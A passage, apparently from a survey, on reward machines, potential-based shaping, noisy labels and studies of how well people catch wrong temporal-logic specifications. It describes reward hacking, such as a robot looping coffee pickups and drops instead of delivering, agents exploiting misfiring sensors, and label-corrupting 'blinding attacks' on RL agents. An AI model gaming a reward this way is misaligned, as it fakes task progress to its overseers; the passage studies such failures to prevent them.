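They tested the method on three crafting tasks, with ten 41 × 41 maps per task and 10 million training steps per agent. Agents with the permissive machine ended with higher rewards than agents with single-plan machines did when their results were combined. On one map where the agent could fetch either gold or a gem, the agent with the permissive machine fetched the gem and finished in 60 steps, as did an agent whose machine allowed only the gem plan. An agent limited to reaching the gold by a rope bridge took 63 steps. An agent limited to the iron bridge couldn't finish the task after training, perhaps more because that route is hard to learn than because of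 the restriction itself.

The permissive machines took longer to train, and the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of actions. The designer also has to write a planning domain instead of a reward machine, and can make mistakes there. If the domain omits grass, no plan includes the rope bridge. A planner also keeps only the orderings that its actions or goal require, so a designer who wants the robot to clean its wheels before entering the office, for reasons unrelated to getting the coffee there, has to specify that order explicitly.

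### Progress rewards that pay repeatedly

If the only reward comes at the end, an agent may wander for a long time before receiving it, so a designer may add smaller rewards along the way. Suppose picking up coffee gives a reward of 0.3, and the designer has fixed the earlier omission so that a drop sends the machine back to Start. Delivery at step 10 still gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9, and the first step is undiscounted.

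A robot that picks up coffee at step 1 and delivers it at step 10 earns

0.3 + 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.69.

A robot that stays at the coffee machine, picking up the coffee at every odd step and dropping it at every even step, earns

0.3 (1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + …) = 0.3 / (1 − 0.81) = 0.3 / 0.19 ≈ 1.58.

The second robot earns more than twice as much and never delivers anything. Rewarding a pickup looks reasonable by itself, and so does letting a drop undo the pickup. Lowering the pickup reward helps only if it falls to about 0.09 or less, because above that the loop earns more than delivery.

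The loop is even more attractive without discounting, since it earns 0.3 × 250 = 75 in a 500-step episode. The robot has no reason to deliver even near the end, because walking to the office would earn a reward of 1 but use the time for four more pickups, worth 1.2.

A loop that gives reward on every pass is sometimes intended. Toro Icarte and colleagues trained a simulated running robot with a machine that gives a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, because the task was to run as many laps as possible.

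Progress rewards can also distort behaviour without a loop. Suppose one coffee machine is two steps away and leads to a delivery at step 15, while another is seven steps away but leads to a delivery at step 12. Without a pickup reward, the robot prefers the second machine, which is worth 0.31, to the first, which is worth 0.23. With a pickup reward of 0.3, it prefers the first, which is now worth 0.50, to the second, at 0.47. Toro Icarte and colleagues saw similar short-sightedness in a learning method that adds a bonus for each completed stage. Their running robot sprinted up to each turning point and overshot it, completing about six laps, compared with nine for a method without the bonus.

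### Why potential-based shaping makes the loop worthless

The standard remedy is potential-based reward shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The designer gives each machine state u a number Φ(u), its potential, and adds

γ Φ(u′) − Φ(u)

to the reward for moving from u to u′. Here γ is the discount factor. The robot gains reward when it moves to a state with a higher potential and loses reward when it falls back.

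To keep the pickup reward at 0.3, set Φ(Start) = 0 and Φ(Carrying) = 1/3. Both end states get a potential of zero. A pickup then pays 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, as before, but a drop now costs 1/3. The drop comes one step after the pickup, so a full loop is worth

0.3 − 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.

| Event | Plain pickup reward | Potential-based version |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up coffee | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Keep carrying it for one step | 0 | −0.033 |
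| Drop it | 0 | −0.333 |
| Deliver it | 1 | 0.667 |
| **Total for picking up and dropping forever** | 1.58 | 0 |
| **Total for delivering at step 10** | 0.69 | 0.39 |

The total for delivery is now exactly 0.9⁹, which is what the robot would earn with no progress reward at all. This happens because the added terms cancel. Over a run through machine states u₀, u₁, …, u_T, their discounted sum is

γᵀ Φ(u_T) − Φ(u₀).

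Every intermediate potential is added once and subtracted once at the same discount, so these terms cancel. If the end states have a potential of zero, or the run goes on forever, only −Φ(u₀) remains. All policies that begin in Start gain or lose the same amount, so their ranking doesn't change.

Individual rewards from a shaped machine can still look alarming. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute potentials automatically from the machine, and they note that in the coffee task their method gives the robot a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration before it has coffee and 1.0 for breaking one afterwards. This doesn't affect the best policy, because the method also gives 0.09 for every step spent waiting in Start, so a robot that waited forever would collect a discounted total of 0.09/0.1 = 0.9 as well. Breaking a decoration only gives the robot that total sooner. A reviewer who checked the rewards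 one at a time would probably report a bug here, and would also approve the plain pickup reward that causes the loop.

It is tempting to fix the odd payment by giving Failed a very low potential, but the cancellation then no longer works. Parac and colleagues use the potential

Φ(u) = |U| − d(u),

where |U| is the number of machine states and d(u) is the smallest number of arrows from u to the accepting state. The accepting state of their coffee machine gets 4, and the failure state gets minus infinity, or in practice minus some large number. Suppose that number is 1,000, success pays 1 and failure pays −1, as in their experiments. Without shaping, a robot should attempt a delivery if its chance of breaking a decoration on the way is below 50%. With shaping it should stay put unless the chance is below about 0.5%. Moves in their gridworld always succeed, so the change is harmless there, but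 it would matter for a robot with slippery wheels.

The extra arrow for {coffee, office} also removes the progress reward, even though the robot can never use that arrow on the map. It puts Start one arrow away from acceptance, the same distance as Carrying, so both get a potential of 3 and picking up coffee earns no more than standing still. Parac and colleagues found that shaping sped up training on the coffee task, but they tested this with learned machines, which need not contain that arrow.

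### When the labels are wrong

A correct reward machine still depends on the labelling function. In *Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies*, Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues (2022) work through an example in which wrong labels make a correct machine withhold a reward the robot has earned.

Their grid has two rows of five squares. The coffee is on the second square of the upper row, the office is on the fourth square of the lower row, and two obstacles stand to the left of the office. A robot walks along the upper row, collects the coffee and steps down into the office. The true labels are

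∅, {coffee}, ∅, ∅, {office}

and the robot deserves a reward of 1. But its sensors also report an obstacle on the coffee square and an office on the square above the real one, so the machine reads

∅, {coffee, obstacle}, ∅, {office}, {office}.

The second label sends the machine to its failure state, where it stays.

Rewriting the machine can't solve this. Suppose a robot that walks into a wall stays where it is, as in the office gridworld. A robot that reaches the square above the office and bumps into the wall then produces the same faulty labels as one that steps down into the office. Only the robot that steps down has delivered the coffee, but no machine that reads these labels can reward it without also rewarding the other.

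The consequences also depend on where the reward comes from. If someone judges the true outcome, a wrong label confuses the robot about its progress but doesn't reward it for failing. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) studies a problem of this kind. It assumes that the machine is right and that a correct labelling function exists, but the agent can't see that function and is still judged by the true labels. If the software instead computes the reward from the sensor's labels, the robot learns to produce those labels. It gets the same reward at a spot where the coffee sensor misfires as at a coffee machine, and it will favour that spot if it is closer to the office.

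### How much noise can a correct machine tolerate?

Even a very accurate sensor can produce many false alarms when the thing it detects is rare. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee sensor that is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. The map has 108 squares, two of them with coffee. If the robot is equally likely to be on any square, the sensor fires correctly in proportion to 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 and falsely in proportion to 106 × 0.01 = 1.06. The chance that there really is coffee when the sensor fires is therefore

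1.98 / (1.98 + 1.06) ≈ 0.65.

The same calculation for the single office square gives 0.48, so a signal from an equally good office sensor is more likely to be false than true.

One response is to count a proposition as true when its probability exceeds a threshold. Another is to keep a belief, meaning a probability for each machine state, and update it after every step. After one signal from the coffee sensor above, the robot's belief is about 0.65 for Carrying and about 0.35 for Start. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (2024) compares both approaches with neural networks that estimate the machine state from the whole history.

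In 2024, Parać and colleagues trained agents on the office gridworld with noisy sensors, set so that a detection was correct with probability 0.9, 0.8 or 0.5. On the assumptions above, a coffee sensor whose detections are correct 80% of the time is right on about 99.5% of squares, and even the 50% sensor is right on about 98%. Still, over 500 steps the 80% sensor would give about two false alarms.

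When only the sensor for the first goal was noisy, agents with a correct hand-written machine learned all three tasks well at every noise level, though noise slowed training. Machines that the software learned from noisy data often did about as well, with exceptions at the higher noise levels. The team also tested the learned machines on the coffee task with all the relevant sensors noisy. The experiments at 0.5 didn't finish within 24 hours, and the practical limit was about 0.75.

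In their 2026 experiments, Parac and colleagues used neural networks for the policies and added a task with moving coloured balls. They again found that agents with a correct machine coped well with one noisy sensor at 0.9 and 0.8. An older method that treated every detection as correct while learning its machine did well on the office tasks with perfect labels, but much worse with noisy ones.

When the coffee, office and decoration sensors were all noisy, agents with a learned machine surprisingly did better than agents with the correct hand-written one. The cause was the extra arrow from Start to the accepting state. At each step there is a small probability that the robot is at the coffee and the office at the same time, and this moves a little of the belief to the accepting state. The software ends an episode once the belief in the two end states reaches 0.5, so some episodes ended before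 the robot had done its task. This probability built up more slowly in the learned machine. A machine that is correct for perfect labels is therefore not always the best one for noisy labels.

In another test the team replaced the artificial sensors with simple classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine false alarms and missed detections and equal 1 for a perfect classifier, were 0.94 for coffee, 0.72 for the office and 0.59 for decorations. Even the agents with the correct machine performed suboptimally. This result deserves some weight because these classifiers are probably more like a real robot's sensors than the artificial ones are, but it covers only the coffee task.

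Results were sensitive to the threshold for accepting detections. When detections were correct 80% of the time, a threshold of 0.7 worked well, but 0.9 rejected every detection. No proposition was then ever true, so the robot could learn nothing about its task.

Using beliefs introduces its own error, because the update treats every signal as new evidence, even when the robot stays on one square and the coffee sensor keeps firing. In an example from Parac and colleagues, the belief in Carrying rises from 0.65 to 0.88 and then 0.96 while the robot stands still. Their agents earn reward as the belief in the accepting state rises, so in principle an agent could gain reward by staying wherever the office sensor misfires. The team reports that the overestimation had little effect in its experiments.

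### Attacks on the labels

An attacker could also cause labelling errors deliberately. In his master's thesis, *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) looked for the easiest way to disrupt a trained agent. His attacker knows as little as possible about the agent's internals and only wants it to perform badly.

A trained agent no longer uses the rewards, so changing them would have no effect. Its policy still depends on the machine state, which the labels determine, so Nodari targeted the labelling function. This function may also be easier to reach than the rest of the system, since a robot with cameras might run its image recognition as a separate program or even on a remote server.

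He illustrates the danger with a simple world in which an agent presses a button on the right to make a cookie appear on the left. After the button press, the machine moves to a second state, where the best policy is to go left. Even when the machine and the policy are both correct, one false label can move the machine to that state too early. The agent then goes left and stays there forever, trying to reach a cookie that doesn't exist.

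Nodari calls his attacks "blinding attacks". Some add random noise, while others target particular events or machine transitions. He tested them in three environments where the agent sees only part of its surroundings. Parac and colleagues, who include Nodari, cite his thesis as evidence that wrong labels significantly reduce performance because agents skip necessary subtasks or pursue the wrong goal.

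### Revising a machine that gets the outcome wrong

If someone labels each run as successful, failed or unfinished, software can compare the label with the machine's final state. A successful run should end in the accepting state, a failed run in the failure state, and an unfinished run in neither. If the labels are perfect, one mismatch proves that the machine is wrong, and several earlier methods then learn a new machine that fits all the runs so far.

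When labels are noisy, a sensor error may cause a mismatch. Parac and colleagues therefore average the disagreement over many episodes and build a new machine only when the average passes a threshold. Their software weighs the number of runs a machine explains against its complexity, so it may reject a correct machine for being too complicated.

Parac and colleagues construct a small example in which the robot succeeds by visiting either A or B. The correct machine needs two arrows. Each arrow adds a penalty of 6 points, and ignoring all the runs to A or all the runs to B adds a share of 10 points, in proportion to how common those runs are. Ignoring the rarer kind never adds more than 5 points, so including the second arrow never lowers the total penalty. The software can switch forever between a machine that accepts only A and one that accepts only B. They consider endless switching unlikely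 in practice, partly because the number of new runs needed for a switch grows from two for most of the early switches to about 500 million by the hundredth machine.

The comparison also misses any fault that doesn't affect an observed run. For example, it would reveal the missing arrow from Carrying to Failed only if the robot broke a vase while carrying coffee and the person judging the episode counted that as a failure.

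## Do people notice a wrong specification when they read it?

A careful reader could catch many of the errors described so far. For example, anyone who studies a diagram of the coffee machine can see whether an arrow leads from Carrying to Failed. This is a large part of the appeal of explicit objectives. Nobody can tell what the task is from a neural network's weights, but a formula or a small automaton fits on a page and has an exact meaning, so people ought to be able to check it before an agent trains on it.

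Researchers have mostly assumed that people notice a wrong specification when they read it, without testing whether they do. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, searched a database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that combined "temporal logic" with words like "interpretable" and "explainable". Of the 38 papers they found, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. Three of the 25 cited social science research in support of their approach. None of the 25 tested whether anyone other than its authors could interpret a specification. A single search won't find every relevant paper, but if one paper in five had run such a test, the chance of finding none in a sample of 25 would be less than 1%.

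### Does every allowed plan win?

Siu and colleagues then ran their own test, using signal temporal logic (STL). STL describes real-valued signals, such as a robot's coordinates, and its operators have time intervals. G_[0,3](y = 1) means y equals 1 at every moment from time 0 to 3, and F_[0,10](x = 4) means x equals 4 at some moment from time 0 to 10.

The 62 participants were members of the public and researchers in formal methods. They judged specifications for a blue team playing capture the flag on a grid. To win, blue had to reach a flag and bring it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. Each participant judged 30 cases, drawn at random from a set of 60. A case consisted of a map and a specification, and blue might follow any plan that satisfied the specification. There were three possible answers:

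- The specification is valid, because blue wins under every plan that satisfies it.
- It is invalid, because no plan can satisfy it.
- It is invalid, because some plan satisfies it and blue still loses.

In this experiment, the intended set I from the first section is the set of plans in which blue wins. A valid specification accepts at least one plan and none outside I. The experiment didn't test for specifications that are too strict, so one that ruled out some winning plans could still count as valid.

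Participants saw each specification in one of three formats: the raw formula, a text version that replaced the symbols with English and indented the nested parts, or a decision tree. They first received instructions and practice questions with feedback, and they earned more money for each correct answer. The specifications were short, at 17 to 49 symbols.

The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Picking among the three answers at random would give 33%, but half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would score about 50%. With 62 participants, the average is uncertain by about five points in either direction, so the result shows that reading the specifications was no better than always answering "valid", but not that it was worse. The scoring also counted rejecting a bad specification for the wrong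 reason as a wrong answer.

Participants preferred the English text, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle.

### A bias towards approval

On valid specifications, correct answers outnumbered wrong ones, with an effect size (Cohen's d) of 0.82, where 0.8 is conventionally large. On specifications that allowed blue to lose, wrong answers outnumbered correct ones, with an effect size of −1.12. This pattern is especially bad for catching specification errors because participants tended to approve the faulty specifications.

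Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. A small example shows how easily this can happen. Suppose the office robot moves one square per step on a grid with two rows. It starts at (0,1) in the upper row, the office is at (4,0) in the lower row, and a vase stands at (2,0). The specification is

G_[0,3](y = 1) ∧ F_[0,10](x = 4 ∧ y = 0).

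This is easy to paraphrase as "stay in the upper row until time 3, and be in the office at some point by time 10." Most readers will picture a robot that walks along the upper row, passes the vase and steps down into the office. The formula also accepts a robot that stands still for three steps, moves down, and walks through the vase to reach the office at step 8. That second plan is enough to show that the specification is unsafe, even though the formula also accepts the first.

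The same bias appears, more weakly, when people judge a single trace. Siu and colleagues reanalysed answers that Greenman and colleagues had collected from students and researchers who knew some LTL. These respondents were right more often than the capture-the-flag participants, but in one of the three rounds, correct answers did not significantly outnumber wrong ones when the trace violated the formula.

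Training helped only a little. Self-rated familiarity with formal methods correlated with the score at ρ = 0.279, which corresponds to about 8% of the variation in people's ranks. (The researchers lowered some of the ratings when a participant's explanation showed that they had misunderstood the term.)

Participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they were right. They were slightly more confident when they were right, but the effect size was only 0.09. The 13 people who knew formal methods well were very confident whether they were right or wrong. That group is too small to rule out a modest difference, but a reviewer's certainty is not good evidence that a specification is correct. Siu and colleagues point out that experts in formal methods rarely practise this kind of checking, and wonder whether training in auditing would prepare people better.

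### Drawing plans before answering

A team from the same laboratory, again including Siu, then tried to raise the scores with active learning, in which students work with the material instead of only reading or hearing it (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*). They recruited 55 adults, mostly from the general public. In their game, a single blue agent had to reach a target within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Each participant judged ten specifications as either valid or invalid.

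A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". The other participants first had to draw plans on the grid, either three that satisfied the specification and won before answering "valid", or one that satisfied it and lost before answering "invalid". For some of these participants, software rejected any plan that violated the specification, while the others got no feedback.

| Group | People who did not give up | Correct (mean ± standard deviation) | Average time |
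|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew plans without feedback | 15 | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
| Drew plans with feedback | 15 | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%. Every group did significantly better than the 50% expected from guessing, but the groups did not differ significantly. The rise from 45% in the earlier experiment doesn't show that active learning worked, because this test had two possible answers instead of three and even the control group scored 62%.

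The experiment does not show that drawing plans is useless, either. The groups were small, so the five-point gap between the control group and the group with feedback has a 95% interval of roughly −6 to +16 points. The experiment also lasted only one session, while much of the evidence for active learning comes from courses lasting a semester or longer.

The drawings are more informative than the scores. Without feedback, 34% of the plans submitted violated the specification, although participants were told that every plan had to satisfy it. Many participants therefore struggled to work out what a specification required of even one plan.

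Understanding individual plans wasn't enough to judge a specification either. When a specification was invalid, people who misjudged it were more likely than the others to have drawn plans that satisfied it. They had found winning plans but missed the losing plans it also allowed. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing plans may focus people on a small part of what the specification allows.

One participant had a much better method. They imagined that the robot wanted to get caught and checked whether the rules allowed it. If the rules didn't, they checked whether the robot could lose by running out of time. A reviewer of the office formula could similarly ask how a robot working against the owner would satisfy it.

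The bias towards approval did not clearly recur in this experiment, since whether a specification was valid had no significant effect on accuracy. Confidence was again a poor guide to accuracy, and people with more experience in science and engineering were more confident even on the questions they got wrong.

### How far the two experiments carry over

In the 2024 experiment, Hurley and colleagues deliberately used coordinates to describe positions in the specifications, because a specification about the distances to the target and to the red players would have made the task trivial. A designer who writes G ¬decoration has chosen a helpful vocabulary, since a reader can see what the formula is for without working out where the vases are. The 65% therefore partly measures how well people can trace coordinates on a map.

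A name like *coffee* is easier to read than a pair of coordinates, but the reader has to trust the labelling function. Names can also encourage people to fill in what they expect. In *Evaluating formal specifications*, Vinter (1998) tested how people reason about Z, a notation that describes software using sets and logic. The results suggested that readers' reasoning depends partly on how much real-world content the terms have and on whether the statements are positive or negative, neither of which should matter to a strictly logical reader.

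Winning a grid game is also an unusually clear goal. The winning conditions are easy to write down, so software could have answered every question in both experiments. Real reviewers are needed when nobody has managed to write the goal down, and checking a specification against such a goal is probably harder. But real reviewers know their own systems and can spend more than a few minutes on each rule. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rules in the capture-the-flag study were much shorter than those of any real system, but that the team does not think people should give up on specifications as a way to explain behaviour.

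### Where readers have done better

Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, tested 25 students near the end of an optional course on Z. Each question gave a small specification and some input data, and the students picked the result. They answered 89% of the questions on mathematical symbols correctly and 79% of those on "if … then" statements. The score fell to 66% for nested "if … then" statements, which are common in specifications of the form assumption → guarantee. It was lowest, at 63%, for operations whose descriptions left some situations out.

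Restricted English, like the FRET sentences in an earlier section, gives similar results. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested 36 people, mostly computer scientists or requirements engineers, on sentences from a language called HanforPL. For each of 17 sentence templates, participants judged whether each of four timing diagrams satisfied the sentence. Those with no training in HanforPL were right 75% of the time and those with some training 79%, which is not a significant difference. Experience with formal logic mattered much more, with a correlation of 0.647.

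Some of the mistakes were systematic. Only 14% of participants correctly judged the first of the four diagrams for the template "once R becomes satisfied, it holds for at least S time units". Guessing would have given about 50%, so most people shared a reading that differed from the official one. The designers of HanforPL made mistakes too. While preparing the study, Henkel and colleagues noticed that "holds after at most" required a condition to last in one template but only to occur briefly in another, because of an oversight in extending the language.

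Property patterns seem easier to read than raw formulas. In *On the Understandability of Temporal Properties Formalized in Linear Temporal Logic*, Czepa and Zdun compared LTL with patterns like those Dwyer and colleagues catalogued, and people understood the patterns better. In *Modeling compliance specifications in linear temporal logic*, Czepa, Amiri and colleagues (2019) had 215 people write specifications instead of reading them, and the patterns again led to more correct answers.

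People with no training in logic can handle simple formulas if software helps. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes ASQ-IT, an interface for asking questions about an agent's behaviour. Beginners were able to use it to express their questions as LTLf formulas and understood the answers, though some had difficulty with the constraints.

Most of these results look far better than 45%, surely in part because many of the readers had training. The tasks also differed. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer asked for the result of one input, and Henkel and colleagues asked about one diagram at a time. The researchers and students in the second section paraphrased formulas, which doesn't require thinking of any particular behaviour, and got them wrong 15% to 24% of the time.

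Siu and Hurley's participants had to consider every behaviour that a specification allows. An agent that can move in four directions or stand still has 5³⁰, or about 10²¹, possible sequences of moves over 30 steps. Nobody can check them all individually, so the reader has to reason about groups of sequences or look for a bad one. A designer may therefore be able to explain a formula correctly without knowing the worst behaviour it allows.

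None of these studies asked the same people to paraphrase a formula and then validate it, so it is unknown how much of the gap comes from differences between the tasks and how much from differences between the readers.

### Later evidence from software

Nobody seems to have repeated either STL experiment. The closest later study is about assertions, which are short checks that a program runs on its own results. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave 86 Python programmers ten short functions each and asked whether an AI-written assertion described each function correctly.

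The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the wrong ones, and their confidence was about 4 out of 5 either way. Programming experience did not predict accuracy. English explanations didn't help overall, and incomplete ones made people more confident than no explanation did.

In one case, the function returned the elements common to two lists, without duplicates. The wrong assertion kept duplicates from the first list, so for the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4] it required [1, 1] instead of [1]. Only 10% of the people who saw this assertion rejected it, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct one accepted it.

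People tended to approve wrong specifications whether they were too strict or too loose. The errors in this study made the specification too strict, because an assertion counted as wrong if it rejected a correct result. The losing plans in capture the flag came from specifications that were too loose.

These rates show how little an approval can be worth. Suppose that 20% of specifications are wrong and that reviewers perform as these programmers did. They approve 51% of the wrong specifications and 74% of the correct ones, so the share of wrong specifications among those approved is

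(0.2 × 0.51) / (0.2 × 0.51 + 0.8 × 0.74) ≈ 0.15.

The review cuts the error rate from 20% to about 15%, and it also turns away a quarter of the good specifications.

Published specifications can contain errors that their writers and users overlooked. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) reports an AI-run audit of a benchmark in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. The audit flagged 80 of the 161 reference specifications as buggy at least once, though a flag is not always a confirmed error. In 48 of the 80, the problem involved a peculiarity of Lean. For example, subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a reader who assumes ordinary arithmetic will see nothing wrong.

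Slow, structured reading can find errors that software misses. For *AuXSpec* (2026), one author read 300 Lean problems, using a set question to compare each component with the English description. The team knows of 14 specification errors in this collection and found nine of them only through this review. In all nine cases, the team had already proved that a runnable version of the specification agreed with the formal one. The proofs succeeded because both versions contained the same mistake.

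Unlike the capture-the-flag participants, this reviewer had experience with Lean and a written description to compare against. Checking one part at a time may also have helped. When Kaufman and colleagues asked ten programmers to think aloud while judging assertions, the ones they judged most accurately tended to be those they could compare with the function clause by clause. Programmers who relied on intuition were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

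## Which checks catch a wrong specification, and which errors get through?

Readers approve many wrong specifications, so it makes sense to run automatic checks before anyone reviews the specification or trains an agent. These checks can't compare a formula with what its author meant, but they can look for formulas that are suspicious whatever the author meant, such as those that no trace can satisfy.

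A mistake from the surveys by Greenman and colleagues makes a good test case. For "red is on exactly once", 24 responses had the form

F(red ∧ X G ¬red).

Eight of the responses came from the specialist symposium. The formula requires a moment when red is on and after which it stays off forever. A light that comes on once satisfies it, but so does one that comes on twice, as in the trace {red}, ∅, {red}, ∅, …, where red never returns after step 2. The formula constrains what happens after the last red step and ignores everything before it. The intended formula is

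F red ∧ G(red → X G ¬red),

which requires red to come on at some step and to stay off after every step where it is on.

### Five automatic checks

The most basic check is satisfiability, which tests whether any trace satisfies the formula. Software such as the Spot library translates the formula into an automaton and searches for an infinite accepting run. If there isn't one, the formula contradicts itself. The check catches G(blue ∧ X ¬blue), which a symposium attendee wrote for a light that alternates between on and off. The "exactly once" formula passes because the trace {red}, ∅, … satisfies it.

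A formula can also be useless because every trace satisfies it. Logicians call such a formula valid, and software detects it by checking that its negation is unsatisfiable. Suppose a designer wants a light that stays on once it has come on, which is G(red → X red), but types F instead of G:

F(red → X red).

A trace violates this formula only if, at every step, red is on and then off one step later, which is impossible. The formula is therefore valid, and an agent trained on it would get full reward whatever it did. The "exactly once" formula also passes the validity check, because a light that never comes on violates it.

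Most specifications contain several requirements, which can be fine individually and still contradict each other. A consistency check joins them with ∧ and tests the result for satisfiability. Andresel and colleagues' tool returns either a trace that satisfies all the requirements or a smaller set that conflicts, so the engineer doesn't have to search the whole list.

Consistency is a weak condition, though. Post, Hoenicke and Podelski (2011), in *Vacuous Real-time Requirements*, give an example with two requirements:

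- If somebody presses a button for more than 5 seconds, an assist function must not then stay off for more than 10 seconds.
- Nobody ever presses the button for more than 3 seconds.

A system can sometimes satisfy two requirements only because one stops the other from ever applying. Post and colleagues' software therefore also looks for requirements that, given all the others, are equivalent to something simpler. They ran it on more than 200 requirements from ten components of Bosch car projects. It found one such case, showed that eight components had none, and couldn't handle the remaining one. Post and colleagues think that these conflicts are frequent in early drafts and that manual reviews remove most, which would fit the low count.

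The check assumes that engineers write only requirements whose effect should be visible. A careful designer may break that assumption by writing both G ¬spill and, as a precaution, G(spill → F mopped). The software would flag the second formula because the first rules out spills, which leaves the second with no effect.

A specification is realizable if some system can satisfy it however the environment behaves. The formula G(beep ↔ X request), where ↔ means "if and only if", requires the robot to beep exactly one step before each request. Some traces satisfy it, but no robot can guarantee it without foreseeing requests. A realizability check would also flag the SpaceWire formula G(¬send U token) from an earlier section, since the device at the other end can make it false by never sending a token. The version with W is realizable because a device that never sends anything satisfies it.

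A learning agent can still do well on an unrealizable formula, since it only has to handle the environment it encounters. Checking realizability also takes time that, in the worst case, grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, whereas checking satisfiability takes memory that grows only polynomially.

If the robot controls the light, the "exactly once" formula is realizable, because the robot can switch the light on once and then leave it off. The formula also accepts every trace that the intended formula accepts, so it conflicts with other requirements only if the intended formula does too. The same is true of any formula whose only fault is being too loose. Satisfiability, consistency and realizability checks test whether an acceptable trace or system exists, and loosening a formula never removes one. These checks are good at finding formulas that are too strict, but not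 the loose ones, which an agent can exploit. The validity check finds a loose formula only if it forbids nothing.

The remaining check looks for parts of a formula that do no work in any system, unlike the vacuity described earlier, which depended on a particular system or policy. Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, replace part of the formula with a fresh proposition x and require the result to hold for every possible x. If the new formula is equivalent to the old one, that part was idle. Their example is

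G(busy → F grant) ∧ G(¬busy → F grant),

in which *busy* is idle because the whole formula just means G F grant.

A formula has an idle part exactly when every system that satisfies it does so vacuously. An idle part clearly makes every such system vacuous. For the converse, suppose no part is idle, so that each part matters in some system that satisfies the formula. These systems can be combined into one that can behave like any of them, and the combined system satisfies the formula non-vacuously because every part matters in it.

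This check exposes some of the operator mistakes from the second section. In (G red) U ¬red, replacing G red with "false" changes nothing, because the formula only requires red to be off at the first step. The same replacement for G ¬red in G(red → G ¬red) also changes nothing, because that formula already means that red is never on.

The result can depend on which version of the check the designer uses. The symposium formula F(blue) U F(blue) is equivalent to F(blue), so replacing only the left F(blue) with "false" shows that the left copy has no effect. A version that replaces both copies makes the formula unsatisfiable and reports no problem. Fisman and colleagues let the user choose between such versions.

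No version of the replacement reveals an idle part in the "exactly once" formula, because giving either occurrence of *red*, or any larger part, its hardest value makes the formula unsatisfiable. The formula therefore passes all five checks. The table shows the results of the checks for some other mistakes.

| Written formula | What the author meant | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| G(blue ∧ X ¬blue) | Blue alternates between on and off | Satisfiability |
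| F(red → X red) | Once red is on, it stays on | Validity |
| G(¬send U token) | Don't send before a token arrives | Realizability |
| G(red → G ¬red) | After red has been on, it stays off | Inherent vacuity |
| (G red) U ¬red | Red is on until it goes off | Inherent vacuity |
| ¬decoration | Never hit a decoration | None |
| G ¬X X X red | Red is never on for three steps in a row | None |
| F(red ∧ X G ¬red) | Red is on exactly once | None |

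The most common writing error, a missing G, gets through because ¬decoration is an ordinary formula that states a different requirement from G ¬decoration.

### How many wrong formulas pass?

Quansah and Bonnah (2026), in *NeuroNL2LTL*, measured how many wrong formulas get past the simplest checks. Their software uses a small language model to translate English requirements into LTL. Only 28% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference answers. They sorted the rest by whether a check stopped them:

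| Wrong formulas | Share |
|---|---|
| Stopped because they were ungrammatical | 8.7% |
| Stopped because they were unsatisfiable | 12.3% |
| Stopped because they were valid | 7.4% |
| Passed | 71.6% |

The share of wrong outputs that pass may be even higher. Quansah and Bonnah also report that 86% of all outputs passed the checks, which would mean that about 81% of the wrong ones did.

Neither figure is a good estimate for human authors. Training rewarded the model for formulas that were grammatical, satisfiable and not valid, so it learned to avoid the errors that these checks detect. The training still helped, because without it only 18% of the formulas matched the reference. Quansah and Bonnah didn't test for realizability or inherent vacuity, either of which might have caught more errors.

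In a sample of 100 wrong formulas that passed, 41 had an operator with the wrong scope, as in (p U q) → r instead of p U (q → r). In 28, the writer confused U with W or another similar operator.

When a formula fails a check, the software also tries to repair it with small edits. Of the repaired formulas, 18% matched the reference, compared with 29% of those that needed no repair. So a formula that someone edited until it passed deserves more suspicion than one that passed the first time.

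### Asking a person about a trace

To catch the "exactly once" error, somebody has to compare what the formula accepts with what they meant. A tool could display example traces that satisfy the formula, but the simplest example is {red}, ∅, …, which looks right. A distinguishing trace is more useful. Given two candidate formulas A and B, software searches for a trace that satisfies

(A ∧ ¬B) ∨ (¬A ∧ B).

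If A is the wrong "exactly once" formula and B is the intended one, every trace that satisfies B also satisfies A. The software can therefore only return traces in which red is on at least twice. Anyone who knows what "exactly once" means will reject {red}, ∅, {red}, ∅, …, which eliminates A. They don't need to know LTL, because they are comparing the trace with an English sentence.

Prasad and colleagues built a tool called PICK around this idea. A language model proposes several formulas. PICK takes two of them, shows the user traces that one accepts and the other rejects, and drops formulas according to the answers until one or none is left. One of their examples is again a light that is on in exactly one state, with these candidates:

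red ∧ F G ¬red

¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red)

The second is correct. The trace ∅, {red}, ∅, … satisfies only the second, and {red}, {red}, ∅, … satisfies only the first.

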